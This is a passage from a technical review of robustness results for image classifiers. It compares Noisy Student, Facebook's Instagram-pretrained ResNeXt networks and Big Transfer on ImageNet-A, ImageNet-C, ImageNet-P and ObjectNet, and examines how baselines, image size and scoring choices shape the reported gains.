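| Noisy Student (L2) | 14.2 | 12.2 | 85.2% | 86.4% |

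The student was 4.8 points more accurate than the supervised L2 at both file sizes, and its flip rate was about half as high, so the lower rate did not come from a loss of accuracy.

The pixel counts are the sizes of the files before Xie and colleagues resized them to the resolution at which each network was trained, which is 475 pixels for L2. The 299-pixel files therefore gave the L2 networks sharper images of the same size than smaller files did, and both L2 networks scored better on them.

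The student that scored 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet had gone through the short final fine-tuning on larger images. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, Xie and colleagues tested the network as it was before this step, because testing at the larger size made the results worse. They don't list that network's clean accuracy beside its ImageNet-C scores, so a reader can't work out its relative mCE. The ImageNet-A table gives no image size for any network.

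Xie and colleagues illustrate the gains with test pictures that the student classified correctly and the supervised L2 did not. The supervised L2 labeled a dragonfly near a dark lotus leaf "bullfrog", and in a picture of sea lions it mistook a buoy for a lighthouse. As a car in an ImageNet-P sequence rotated slightly, the supervised L2 changed its answer from "racing car" to "car wheel" to "fire engine", while the student's answers stayed much steadier. The team picked these examples to make the point, but the student's 34.1-point lead on the 7,500 photos in ImageNet-A means that it was right and the supervised L2 wrong on at least 2,550 of them.

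### One baseline row, two Facebook networks

The Noisy Student paper opens with a summary table that has a row for the previous state of the art: 86.4% on ImageNet, 61.0% on ImageNet-A, 45.7 on ImageNet-C and 27.8 on ImageNet-P. The row combines scores from two versions of a Facebook network. The 86.4% comes from the version with FixRes, a technique that briefly retrains a network on larger images to match the size used in testing. The other three scores come from the version without FixRes, which gets 85.4% on ImageNet. The caption refers to "models" in the plural, but a reader who takes the row for one network will overestimate by one point the ImageNet accuracy of the version tested for robustness.

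The three robustness scores come from Orhan, who tested the networks after Facebook released them. Orhan tested all four sizes listed on *WSL Images*, Facebook Research's download page for the networks, along with a ResNeXt-101 of the smallest of these sizes, trained only on ImageNet.

| ResNeXt-101 | Weights | Pre-trained on Instagram | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet-A top-1 | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR |
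|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32x8d | 88 million | No | 79.3% | 10.2% | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1 |
| 32x8d | 88 million | Yes | 82.2% | 45.4% | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8 |
| 32x16d | 193 million | Yes | 84.2% | 53.1% | 48.8 | 65.0 | 32.7 |
| 32x32d | 466 million | Yes | 85.1% | 58.1% | 47.0 | 63.8 | 29.7 |
| 32x48d | 829 million | Yes | 85.4% | 61.0% | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 |

The two 32x8d rows are the most useful because the networks have the same architecture, and Orhan attributes any difference between them to the training data. Instagram pre-training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 10.2% to 45.4% and cut the mCE from 66.6 to 51.7. The relative mCE also fell, from 91.1 to 65.6, so the pre-trained network lost less accuracy to corruption as well as starting from a better clean score. However, the pre-trained network also had far more training. One pass through a billion photos involves as many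 images as about 770 passes through ImageNet.

Pre-training helped more on two of the tests than widening the pre-trained network from 88 million to 829 million weights. It accounted for 35 of the 51 points between the top and bottom rows on ImageNet-A, and 15 of the 21 on ImageNet-C. The extra width helped more with the flip rate, accounting for 11 points compared with 7 from pre-training.

Xie and colleagues say the Facebook network was trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Orhan gives a figure of about 1 billion for the released networks, which produced the baseline scores. The difference affects how data-efficient Noisy Student looks, because JFT's 300 million images are about a twelfth of the first figure but nearly a third of the second.

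### From 16.6% to 61.0% on ImageNet-A

When Google announced Noisy Student in November 2019, it claimed in the abstract that accuracy on ImageNet-A had risen from 16.6% to 74.2%. In the conclusion, it called the new model "approximately 57%" more accurate than the previous best, meaning 57 percentage points. From January 2020, the abstract gave a rise from 61.0% to 83.7%. Both baselines are Orhan's scores for Facebook's largest network. He published 16.6% in the August 2019 version of his study and replaced it with 61.0% on 9 December 2019.

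| ResNeXt-101 | August 2019 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 32x8d, ImageNet only | 2.3% | 10.2% |
| 32x8d, Instagram | 8.5% | 45.4% |
| 32x16d, Instagram | 11.3% | 53.1% |
| 32x32d, Instagram | 14.9% | 58.1% |
| 32x48d, Instagram | 16.6% | 61.0% |

Limiting the answers to ImageNet-A's 200 classes would raise the scores, but it does not appear to explain the change, because Orhan states in both August and December, in the same words, that he measured accuracy on those classes only.

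Both versions report the same five networks, and only the ImageNet-A scores differ. Each network's ordinary accuracy and its ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores are the same in both versions, so a different network does not explain the change either.

The test set also seems to have stayed the same. In the January 2020 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues still describe 7,500 images in 200 classes and still report 6.1% for ResNet-152 and 7.3% for the larger ResNeXt-101, the scores that Google's team had copied in November.

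The remaining possible explanation is a change in the evaluation itself. All five scores rose, by factors between 3.7 and 5.3, as they might if Orhan had corrected a mistake in the code that scored ImageNet-A. For instance, if the August code had left the other 800 classes available as answers, every network would have scored too low. The nearest outside check slightly favours the later figures. Hendrycks and colleagues got 5.9% and 7.3% from two ResNeXt-101s trained on ImageNet alone, while Orhan's ImageNet-only ResNeXt-101 went from 2.3% to 10.2%. Neither of Orhan's scores matches theirs, but 10.2% is proportionally closer to 7.3% than 2.3% is to 5.9%.

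This is a guess. Orhan doesn't explain the revision in the December text or the submission history, and Xie and colleagues don't mention that their baseline had changed. But in January they thanked Hendrycks and Orhan for help with robustness evaluation, so the groups had probably been in touch.

The change reversed one of Orhan's conclusions. In August he counted ImageNet-A among the Facebook networks' failures, writing that accuracy there "remains low" and that more data of the same kind was unlikely to be enough. In December he listed it among their successes and said it was unclear whether more data would be enough.

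It also undercuts Xie and colleagues' description, in the first version of Google's paper, of the gains from weakly labelled data as modest. That description was fair for the August scores, in which Instagram pre-training raised one architecture from 2.3% to 8.5%. In the December scores, the same pre-training added 35 points, and the largest Facebook network scored 61.0%, well above the supervised L2.

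Noisy Student's score rose by 9.5 points between the two versions while its baseline rose by 44.4, so the claimed gain shrank from 57.6 points to 22.7. The model got 4.5 times as many of the photos right as the previous record holder in November, and 1.4 times as many in January. The January model was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet, at 88.4% compared with 87.4%. Xie and colleagues do not say whether the better model accounts for the whole 9.5-point rise or whether they also changed how they scored their own model.

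### The same network without the extra images

Facebook's network differs from the Noisy Student model in design, size, training photos and the source of its labels. The supervised L2 has the same design and size as the Noisy Student model and was tested on the same files. The table gives the Noisy Student model's gain over every available baseline on each test.

| Test | Baseline | Baseline score | Noisy Student score | Gain |
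|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Facebook, abstract of November 2019 | 16.6% | 74.2% | 57.6 |
| ImageNet-A | Facebook, abstract of January 2020 | 61.0% | 83.7% | 22.7 |
| ImageNet-A | Supervised L2 | 49.6% | 83.7% | 34.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Facebook at 224 pixels, student at 299 (abstract) | 45.7 | 28.3 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Facebook, both at 224 | 45.7 | 30.0 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet-C | Supervised L2, both at 224 | 47.5 | 30.0 | 17.5 |
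| ImageNet-C | Supervised L2, both at 299 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet-P | Facebook at 224 pixels, student at 299 (abstract) | 27.8 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet-P | Facebook, both at 224 | 27.8 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet-P | Supervised L2, both at 224 | 27.2 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-P | Supervised L2, both at 299 | 23.7 | 12.2 | 11.5 |

The abstract's ImageNet-C claim compares the student's score on 299-pixel images with the Facebook network's score on 224-pixel images. The gain is 17.4, but it falls to 15.7 when both networks are tested on 224-pixel images, so the mismatch accounts for about a tenth of it. On ImageNet-P, the mismatch raises the gain from 13.6 to 15.6. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this for ImageNet-P, where they give both of the student's scores in the text and call the 224-pixel one the "direct comparison". For ImageNet-C they give only the 299-pixel score in the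 text, although the table beside it has both. The paper has no 299-pixel score for the Facebook network, so the two networks can't be compared at that size.

Moving from 224 to 299 pixels lowers the supervised L2's mCE by 5.0 and the student's by 1.7. At 224 pixels the supervised L2 is slightly worse than the Facebook baseline, with 47.5 against 45.7. At 299 it beats that baseline with 42.5, although it was trained only on ImageNet photos. Using the abstract's method of comparison, Google could have claimed an ImageNet-C record for a network without Noisy Student training. The supervised L2 also beat the Facebook network on ImageNet-P, narrowly at 224 pixels and clearly at 299.

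The gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P remain despite this. At 224 pixels, the student's mCE is 37% lower than the supervised L2's, its flip rate is 48% lower, and its accuracy on the corrupted images is 13.9 points higher. At 299 pixels, its mCE is 33% lower, its flip rate is 49% lower, and its accuracy is 11.2 points higher.

On ImageNet-A, the supervised L2 is a weaker baseline than the Facebook network, so Noisy Student's gain over it is larger than the gain reported in the January 2020 abstract. The L2 is a well-designed network, and with training on labelled photos alone it roughly matched the Instagram-trained Facebook network on corrupted and perturbed images, but it scored 11.4 points lower on ImageNet-A. This fits Orhan's measurements, in which Instagram pre-training helped most on ImageNet-A.

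Orhan's pair of 32x8d networks can also be compared with Google's pair of L2 networks. In each pair, the networks share an architecture, but only one was trained on extra photos.

| | ResNeXt-101 32x8d, without and with Instagram photos | EfficientNet-L2, without and with Noisy Student training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1 | 79.3% to 82.2% | 85.5% to 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A top-1 | 10.2% to 45.4% | 49.6% to 83.7% |
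| mCE (224 pixels for L2) | 66.6 to 51.7 | 47.5 to 30.0 |
| mFR (224 pixels for L2) | 46.1 to 38.8 | 27.2 to 14.2 |

In both pairs, ordinary accuracy rose by 2.9 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by about 35. The match is partly coincidence, since the two pairs start from very different levels. But the ImageNet-A gains were nearly the same even though Facebook's network learned from hashtags and Google's from another network's predictions, so they may be due more to the extra photos than to the kind of label. Part of the gain could also come from how the test was built. The networks used to filter ImageNet-A were trained on ImageNet photos, and a network that has also trained on many other photos is less likely to repeat their mistakes.

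The two pairs differ more on the other tests. Noisy Student training cut the mCE by 37% and the flip rate by 48%, while Instagram pre-training cut them by 22% and 16%. Noise is a plausible explanation, because it trains much the same consistency that the flip rate measures. The comparison can't confirm this, because the architectures, photos and amount of training also differ between the pairs.

### What the supervised network controls for

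Comparing the student with the supervised L2, rather than with a ResNeXt, rules out architecture and number of weights as explanations for their difference in results. It also controls for the file sizes on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

The two L2 networks still differ in extra photos, pseudo labels, noise, repeated rounds and amount of training, all at once. In the last round the student processed 28 unlabelled images for every labelled one, so if both networks made the same number of passes through the labelled photos, the student processed 29 times as many images in total. A supervised network trained for as long on the labelled photos alone would have been a closer match, though it might only have memorised them.

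The November version of Google's Noisy Student model scored 87.4% on ImageNet and 74.2% on ImageNet-A. The later version scored one point higher on ImageNet and 9.5 points higher on ImageNet-A. If both versions were scored the same way, this weakly suggests that a substantial part of the 34-point gain over the supervised L2 on ImageNet-A came from refining an existing Noisy Student model, not from the basic step of adding pseudo-labelled photos.

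The student's gain over the supervised L2 required no new human labels, since all the pseudo labels derive from ImageNet's own labels. Facebook's network depended on users' hashtags. Xie and colleagues call the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P surprising because they had not deliberately optimised the method for robustness. Orhan had made the same point about the Facebook networks, whose resistance to attacks was not a deliberate aim of their training either.

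## Big Transfer and the effect of more data and larger models

Xie and colleagues used the photos in JFT-300M but ignored the labels. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), a Google group in Zürich, trained on the labels too. They train a network once on a large labelled collection (pre-training), then adapt it to each new task by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on that task's own images. The method uses no teacher, no pseudo labels and no heavy distortion of the pre-training images, so later tests of BiT networks show how much robustness improves with more photos and a larger network without those techniques.

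### The recipe

Kolesnikov and colleagues pre-trained the same network on three collections of very different sizes.

| Model | Pre-training images | Number of images | Classes | Passes through the images | ImageNet top-1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 90 | 81.3% |
| BiT-M | ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | About 21,000 | 90 | 85.4% |
| BiT-L | JFT-300M | About 300 million | 18,291 | 40 | 87.5% |

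ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection, and the yearly contest used part of it. About 20% of JFT's automatic labels are noisy. The network is a ResNet-152x4, which has 152 layers and makes every hidden layer four times the usual width. It has 928 million weights, nearly twice as many as EfficientNet-L2.

The main change to the standard ResNet concerns normalization, which keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale during training. A normalization layer replaces each value $a$ with

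$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a set of related values. Batch normalization, the usual choice at the time, takes that set from all the images in the current training batch, or from the share of them on one chip. Group normalization takes it from a single image, over a group of the network's channels (a channel is the output of one filter).

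Batch normalization works badly when each chip holds few images, and a very large network leaves memory for only a few. BiT split its batches of 4,096 images across 512 chips, so each chip held eight. The chips could pool their statistics, but that slows training, and Kolesnikov and colleagues cite evidence that statistics over very large batches make a network generalise worse. Batch normalization also stores running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for use at test time, and these need adjusting when the network moves to a new task. Group normalization avoids this adjustment because it stores no running averages.

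In a test on a ResNet-50 with batches of 4,096, group normalization alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than five points. Adding weight standardization, which applies the same kind of rescaling to each filter's weights, recovered the loss.

| Normalization | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-1 with weight standardization | Average accuracy on 19 other tasks | The same with weight standardization |
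|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 75.6% | 75.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Group | 70.2% | 76.0% | 68.8% | 70.4% |

On ImageNet itself the combination is barely better than batch normalization. The larger benefit, 2.7 points, appears when the network moves to other tasks.

In Big Transfer, more data helped only when the network and the training time grew with it. A ResNet-50 of ordinary width did no better when trained on JFT than on the much smaller ImageNet-21k, and sometimes did worse. The standard ImageNet schedule processes about 100 million images, and a network trained on ImageNet-21k for that many images was worse at ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet alone. It did better only when it trained on more images (the paper tested three and ten times the standard number). On JFT, a ResNet-101x3 seemed to have stopped improving after eight GPU-weeks, but its progress was clear after eight GPU-months.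 A lab that tried a bigger dataset with its usual network and schedule could easily have concluded that extra data was useless.

For fine-tuning, the group wrote a fixed rule, BiT-HyperRule, instead of searching for the best settings on every task. It looks only at the size of the images and the number of labelled examples:

- Images smaller than 96 by 96 pixels become 160 by 160, from which training takes random crops of 128 by 128. Larger images become 512 by 512, with crops of 480 by 480.
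- Tasks with fewer than 20,000 examples get 500 training steps, tasks with fewer than 500,000 get 10,000 steps, and larger ones get 20,000.
- Tasks with at least 20,000 examples also get MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

ImageNet is in the largest group. Its 20,000 steps of 512 images amount to about eight passes through the training set, which is very little for a network of this size.

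### BiT and Noisy Student compared

BiT-L and the final Noisy Student model, L2, both used JFT and processed similar numbers of images. BiT-L made 40 passes through 300 million photos, or about 12 billion images, and L2 processed about 13 billion in its last round of training. L2's images were about twice as wide, however, and it went through three rounds.

Noisy Student and BiT-L differ in almost every other way. The Noisy Student model learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the start, on photos the team selected because they resembled those classes. BiT-L learned JFT's 18,291 classes and was trained on ImageNet only during fine-tuning. Its pre-training used none of Noisy Student's three kinds of noise, and its images were only cropped and mirrored.

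Kolesnikov and colleagues call Noisy Student a specialist method because its whole training run depends on knowing the target task. It scored higher than BiT-L on ImageNet, 88.4% against 87.5%, but a new task would require another long training run, whereas BiT needs to be pre-trained only once.

### What Google claimed for BiT

In its abstract, Big Transfer claims that BiT-L reached 87.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and 76.3% on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. The tasks include classifying ordinary photos, satellite images and medical images, and counting objects in computer-generated scenes. The best earlier general-purpose networks had reached 86.4% on ImageNet and 70.5% on VTAB. When fine-tuned on only ten photos per class, BiT-L reached 76.8% on ImageNet.

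Kolesnikov and colleagues base their robustness claim on ObjectNet, an MIT test set on which BiT-L reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.0%. They report no scores on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C and do not cite the papers that introduced those tests.

In *Open-Sourcing BiT*, Google's blog post of 21 May announcing the release, Beyer and Kolesnikov (2020) also present the ObjectNet score as a test of BiT's robustness and describe it as almost 25 points above the previous best. They don't mention ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C either, although they refer readers to Noisy Student as related work. They released BiT-M, which was trained on public photos, but not BiT-L, which produced the headline scores, so researchers outside Google could run the robustness tests on BiT-M but not on BiT-L.

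An appendix to the BiT paper describes another robustness test. The group cut out 81 objects from 20 ImageNet classes and pasted each onto 41 varied backgrounds, including places where the objects would be unlikely to appear, which gave 3,321 pictures. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy on these pictures levelled off even as ordinary accuracy rose. For larger networks pre-trained on more data, the two rose together. BiT-L tended to name the pasted object whatever was behind it, while ImageNet-trained networks also named absent things that would have suited the background. This is the cow-on-the-grass problem, and the test suggests that training on more varied photos reduces it. The test is small, though, and was built by the same group that made BiT.

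### ObjectNet and the problem of clutter

Andrei Barbu and colleagues at MIT published ObjectNet in 2019. They crowdsourced new photographs of everyday objects in unusual poses, from unusual viewpoints and in cluttered natural scenes. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and 18,574 of its images belong to them. Its images weren't chosen because a particular network got them wrong, as ImageNet-A's were, so a model can't score well by making different mistakes from ResNet-50.

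Clutter is a separate problem, because a photo labelled "frying pan" may also show a kettle, a towel and a chopping board. A classifier that predicts "kettle" gets no credit, even though the photo contains one. Ali Borji raised this in *ObjectNet dataset: Reanalysis and correction* (2020), which supplied boxes marking the labelled object so that a classifier can work on the object instead of the whole scene. Kolesnikov and colleagues report BiT's scores with and without the boxes.

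Big Transfer's headline figure of 80.0% is a top-5 accuracy, which makes the task easier because a model with five guesses can name both a kettle and a pan in the same image. This also makes the figure look better than it should beside Noisy Student's 83.7% on ImageNet-A, which is a top-1 accuracy on a different test. Neither the two scores nor the gains of almost 25 and almost 23 points are comparable.

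### Separating photos, training time and network size

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung et al., July 2020) reported BiT's results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. The fourteen researchers all worked at Google and included all seven of BiT's authors, so this is not an independent check. They plot the networks' accuracy on the two tests in charts, and the numbers they print are relative reductions in error. If one network gets 80% of the images wrong and another gets 60%, the reduction is 25%.

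Their main experiment varied the parts of the BiT recipe independently. They pre-trained networks with every combination of five dataset sizes (1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million images) and five training lengths (from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps). They did this for a ResNet-50 and for a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, using images from either ImageNet-21k or JFT. They then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet in the same way.

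The table gives some results for the ResNet-101x3 with ImageNet-21k photos. Each figure is the reduction in error compared with the network in the first row. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photos for the ImageNet classes. Its makers tried to repeat ImageNet's original collection process.

| Images | Steps | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 112,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
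| 1.28 million | 457,000 | 2.6% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 1.28 million | 1.12 million | 0.3% | 0.2% | −4.9% | −3.7% |
| 13 million | 112,000 | 20.7% | 25.9% | 25.7% | 16.7% |
| 13 million | 457,000 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 32.6% | 24.6% |
| 13 million | 1.12 million | 31.6% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 25.4% |

The comparison between the first and fourth rows is the most informative. Both networks trained for 112,000 steps of 1,024 images, but one trained on each photo about 90 times, while the other trained on ten times as many photos about nine times each. The network with more photos made a fifth fewer errors on ImageNet-A and a quarter fewer on ImageNet-C. Longer training helped only when there were enough photos. Training ten times as long on the original 1.28 million brought no improvement, and it made the network worse on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, probably because the network had begun to memorise its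 training images.

Network size had a similar effect. This table shows the reduction in error from replacing the ResNet-50 with the ResNet-101x3, with the same photos and number of steps.

| Images | Steps | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 112,000 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| 13 million | 112,000 | 18.9% | 22.1% | 20.7% | 12.6% |
| 13 million | 1.12 million | 24.1% | 28.2% | 18.0% | 16.4% |

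The larger network was hardly better than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A when trained on 1.28 million photos, but it made about a quarter fewer errors when trained on 13 million with the longest schedule. The extra photos and longest schedule reduced the larger network's ImageNet-A error by 31.6%. Combining the two tables gives a reduction of about 11% for the ResNet-50. Results were similar with subsets of JFT, where the larger network's error after the longest schedule on 13 million photos was 21.0% lower than the ResNet-50's on ImageNet-A and 27.2% lower on ImageNet-C.

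The comparison between Noisy Student and the supervised L2 could not separate the effects of these ingredients. Djolonga and colleagues kept augmentation and fine-tuning fixed, used ordinary labels throughout, and still found large gains on both tests in Google's Noisy Student claim, so noise and pseudo labels are not necessary for such gains. Their result for longer training also makes it less likely that the supervised L2 would have caught up if it had trained longer on its labelled photos. That inference is weaker because L2 was trained with RandAugment, which delays memorisation.

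The experiment used at most 13 million photos, far fewer than the 81 million distinct JFT photos used to train Noisy Student. It included no noise, so it cannot show how much adding noise helps once a model has the extra photos. It also did not vary depth and width separately.

### How the gains compare with ordinary accuracy

Djolonga and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks improve robustness disproportionately, but ImageNet accuracy only marginally. They don't report the same grid of results for ImageNet's own validation images, so ImageNet-V2 is the nearest substitute. Training the ResNet-101x3 on ten times as many photos for ten times as many steps cut its error by 32.3% on ImageNet-V2, 31.6% on ImageNet-A, 38.7% on ImageNet-C and 25.4% on ObjectNet. By this measure, the gains on the harder tests were roughly in line with the gain on ordinary photos, and only the gain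 on ImageNet-C was clearly larger.

The disagreement comes from whether improvement is measured in accuracy points or as a relative reduction in error. Suppose a network gets 90% of ImageNet-A and 30% of an ordinary test set wrong. Cutting both errors by a third adds 30 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A and 10 on the ordinary set. BiT's improvement on ImageNet can also look small or large depending on the measure. From BiT-S to BiT-L, accuracy rose by only 6.2 points, but error fell by a third, from 18.7% to 12.5%.

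The earlier Facebook and Google comparisons look different when expressed as relative reductions in error, as in the table. The last column uses mCE for those two pairs, with L2 at 299 pixels.

| Comparison | Ordinary photos | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x3, 13 million photos and 1.12 million steps, against 1.28 million photos and 112,000 steps | 32% (ImageNet-V2) | 32% | 39% |
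| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, with and without Instagram photos | 14% (ImageNet) | 39% | 22% |
| EfficientNet-L2, with and without Noisy Student training | 20% (ImageNet) | 68% | 33% |

Noisy Student's gain on ImageNet-C is within the range that longer training on more photos with ordinary labels produced. Its gain on ImageNet-A is larger than Djolonga and colleagues' experiment would lead one to expect. Noisy Student removed two thirds of L2's errors there, more than three times the proportion it removed on ordinary ImageNet. Something about Noisy Student, or about L2's size and starting point, produced the extra gain, but the table cannot identify the cause because the rows start from very different error rates and the data sizes differ.

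Across a wider set of 39 networks, including BiT models and three of the smaller Noisy Student networks, ImageNet accuracy predicted the other scores well. Its rank correlation, where 1 means that two tests put the networks in exactly the same order, was 0.93 with both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, 0.84 with ObjectNet and 0.99 with ImageNet-V2. The rank correlation between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C was 0.97.

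Djolonga and colleagues also tried to predict which of 12 families a network belonged to from its scores. Adding the ImageNet-A score or the ImageNet-C average to ImageNet accuracy did little to improve the predictions. Scores on ObjectNet and two sets of video frames helped more. The researchers caution that a different collection of networks might give a different result. This finding supports using ObjectNet to test the BiT claim, since it adds more information to ImageNet accuracy than ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C does.

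### Moving, turning and shrinking the object

To find out why scale helped, Djolonga and colleagues built a test called SI-Score, using the same cut-and-paste approach as BiT's out-of-context test. They pasted 614 objects from 62 classes onto 867 nature backgrounds and varied the object's size, position or angle, one at a time. For each network, they measured how far accuracy fell from its best level as the property changed.

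When objects filled about a tenth of the picture, the ResNet-101x3 pre-trained on 1.3 million ImageNet-21k photos kept 47% of its best accuracy, and the one pre-trained on 13 million kept about 60%. The ResNet-50 improved by a similar amount, from 40% to 54%. When the object was turned by about 120 degrees, the extra photos helped the larger network more, raising it from 47% to 60% of its best accuracy, while the ResNet-50 went only from 52% to 53%. With more photos, both networks also depended less on the object being near the centre.

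The pictures are artificial, but objects in real photographs also vary in size, position and angle, and ObjectNet deliberately varies the angle. A network that copes better with small, off-centre or tilted objects should do better on ObjectNet, which may explain BiT's gain there. This explanation applies less to ImageNet-C, which changes only the quality of the image and leaves the objects in place.

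## Other explanations for the gains: image size, augmentation and overlapping images

A network's score on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C can rise for reasons that have little to do with more robust recognition. The network may receive the test photos at a larger size, or it may have trained on distortions like those in the test or on some of the test photos themselves. Xie and colleagues discuss the distortions at some length. They discuss image size only for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, and do not discuss whether their training data included ImageNet-A photos.

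### Why objects look smaller in testing than in training

In standard training, a program cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photo's area and stretches it to a fixed size, usually 224 pixels across. In testing, the program shrinks the photo until its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle. A training crop usually covers only part of the photo, so stretching it magnifies its contents, and the same object tends to look larger in training than in testing.

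Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, calculated the size of this mismatch. The four researchers worked at Facebook. If a training crop keeps a fraction $\sigma$ of the photo's width, the object's apparent width in testing, relative to training, is

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{K^{\text{image}}_{\text{test}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

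where $K_{\text{train}}$ is the size of the training crop (224) and $K^{\text{image}}_{\text{test}}$ is the size to which the program first shrinks the test photo (256). Averaged over all the random crops, the ratio is about 0.8. For the smallest crops it is about a third.

Test images 1.25 times as large, or about 280 pixels across, should cancel the average mismatch. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels roughly matched this prediction, with ImageNet accuracy of 77.0% at 224 pixels, a peak of 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. Very large images lower accuracy because they change the values that reach the final layer. Just before that layer, a ResNet-50 averages each feature over a grid of positions, 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. Averages over more positions are less spread out, and the final layer was not trained on such values.

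Touvron and colleagues' FixRes technique corrects this by retraining only the last layers at the larger size. It brought the ResNet-50 to 79.0% at 384 pixels and raised Facebook's largest Instagram-trained network from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320.

Xie and colleagues used the same technique, training L2 at 475 pixels and testing it on ordinary ImageNet at 800. A round of training took six days and would have taken about 17 days at 800 pixels. The Facebook group's 2020 follow-up note, also titled *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, gives L2's training size as 800 pixels. This is probably a mistake, since the table of network sizes by Xie and colleagues lists 475 for training and 800 for testing.

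### The input sizes behind 83.7% and 61.0%

Xie and colleagues do not state the image size for their ImageNet-A score of 83.7%, but it was probably 800 pixels. They say they ran the robustness tests on their best model, which scored 88.4% on ImageNet after a final round of training on larger images. A footnote makes an exception only for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

The Facebook network's 61.0%, measured by Orhan, probably comes from 224-pixel images. Orhan also reports 85.4% for the network on ordinary ImageNet, the same accuracy that Touvron and colleagues report at 224 pixels. They report 86.1% at 288 pixels, after FixRes.

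If both inferences are right, the student received nearly 13 times as many pixels per photo as the network it beat. An object that spans a tenth of the photo's width is 22 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and 80 in an 800-pixel one. The extra detail could matter more on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photos if the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small.

FixRes gives a conservative estimate of the effect of image size. It removed about 7% of the Facebook network's errors on ordinary ImageNet. Removing 7% of the network's ImageNet-A errors would raise its score from 61.0% to about 63.7%, closing less than 3 points of its 22.7-point gap with the student. But image size may matter much more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet.

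### Zooming in on ImageNet-A

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much framing matters on several ImageNet test sets. The researchers resized each photo to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and cut a 224-pixel square around each of nine grid points, giving 324 versions of every photo. The six networks tested included AlexNet, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on images and text from the internet.

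Enlarging each ImageNet-A photo and cropping to its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Part of that gain could come from the dataset's filtering, which leaves ResNet-50 wrong on almost every photo, so any new view could correct some of its errors. But ViT-B/32, which was not used in the filtering, also gained about 15 points, from 9.64% to 24.69%.

The team also calculated an upper bound by counting a photo as correct if the network classified at least one version of it correctly. They did this for all 324 versions and for the 36 most useful ones.

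| Network | Standard crop | Any of 36 versions | Any of 324 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64% | 68.43% | 78.03% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 18% | 100% |

The last column is nearly useless for ImageNet-A, which has only 200 classes. The random baseline of 100% assumes that guesses never repeat, but even with repeats, random guessing would get about 80% of the photos right in 324 tries, more than ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32. The 36-version column is more informative. ResNet-50's 55.68% is three times the random score, so the network can recognise many of these photos if something else chooses the framing, which doesn't happen in an ordinary test.

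Taesiri and colleagues also found a strong centre bias. When they allowed zooms around only one grid position, the centre beat the worst of the other eight positions by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, compared with 1 to 5 on the other sets. They warn that a network could improve on both tests by learning to zoom in on the middle of the photo, without getting better at recognising unusual forms or poses.

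This less clearly applies to networks trained on huge web collections. Zooming in on the centre helped every ImageNet-trained network but did not help CLIP, even on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some background around an object to recognise it. The Facebook network and the Noisy Student model were also trained on hundreds of millions of web photos, or close to it, and may already recognise small objects well. Taesiri and colleagues did not test zooming on either model.

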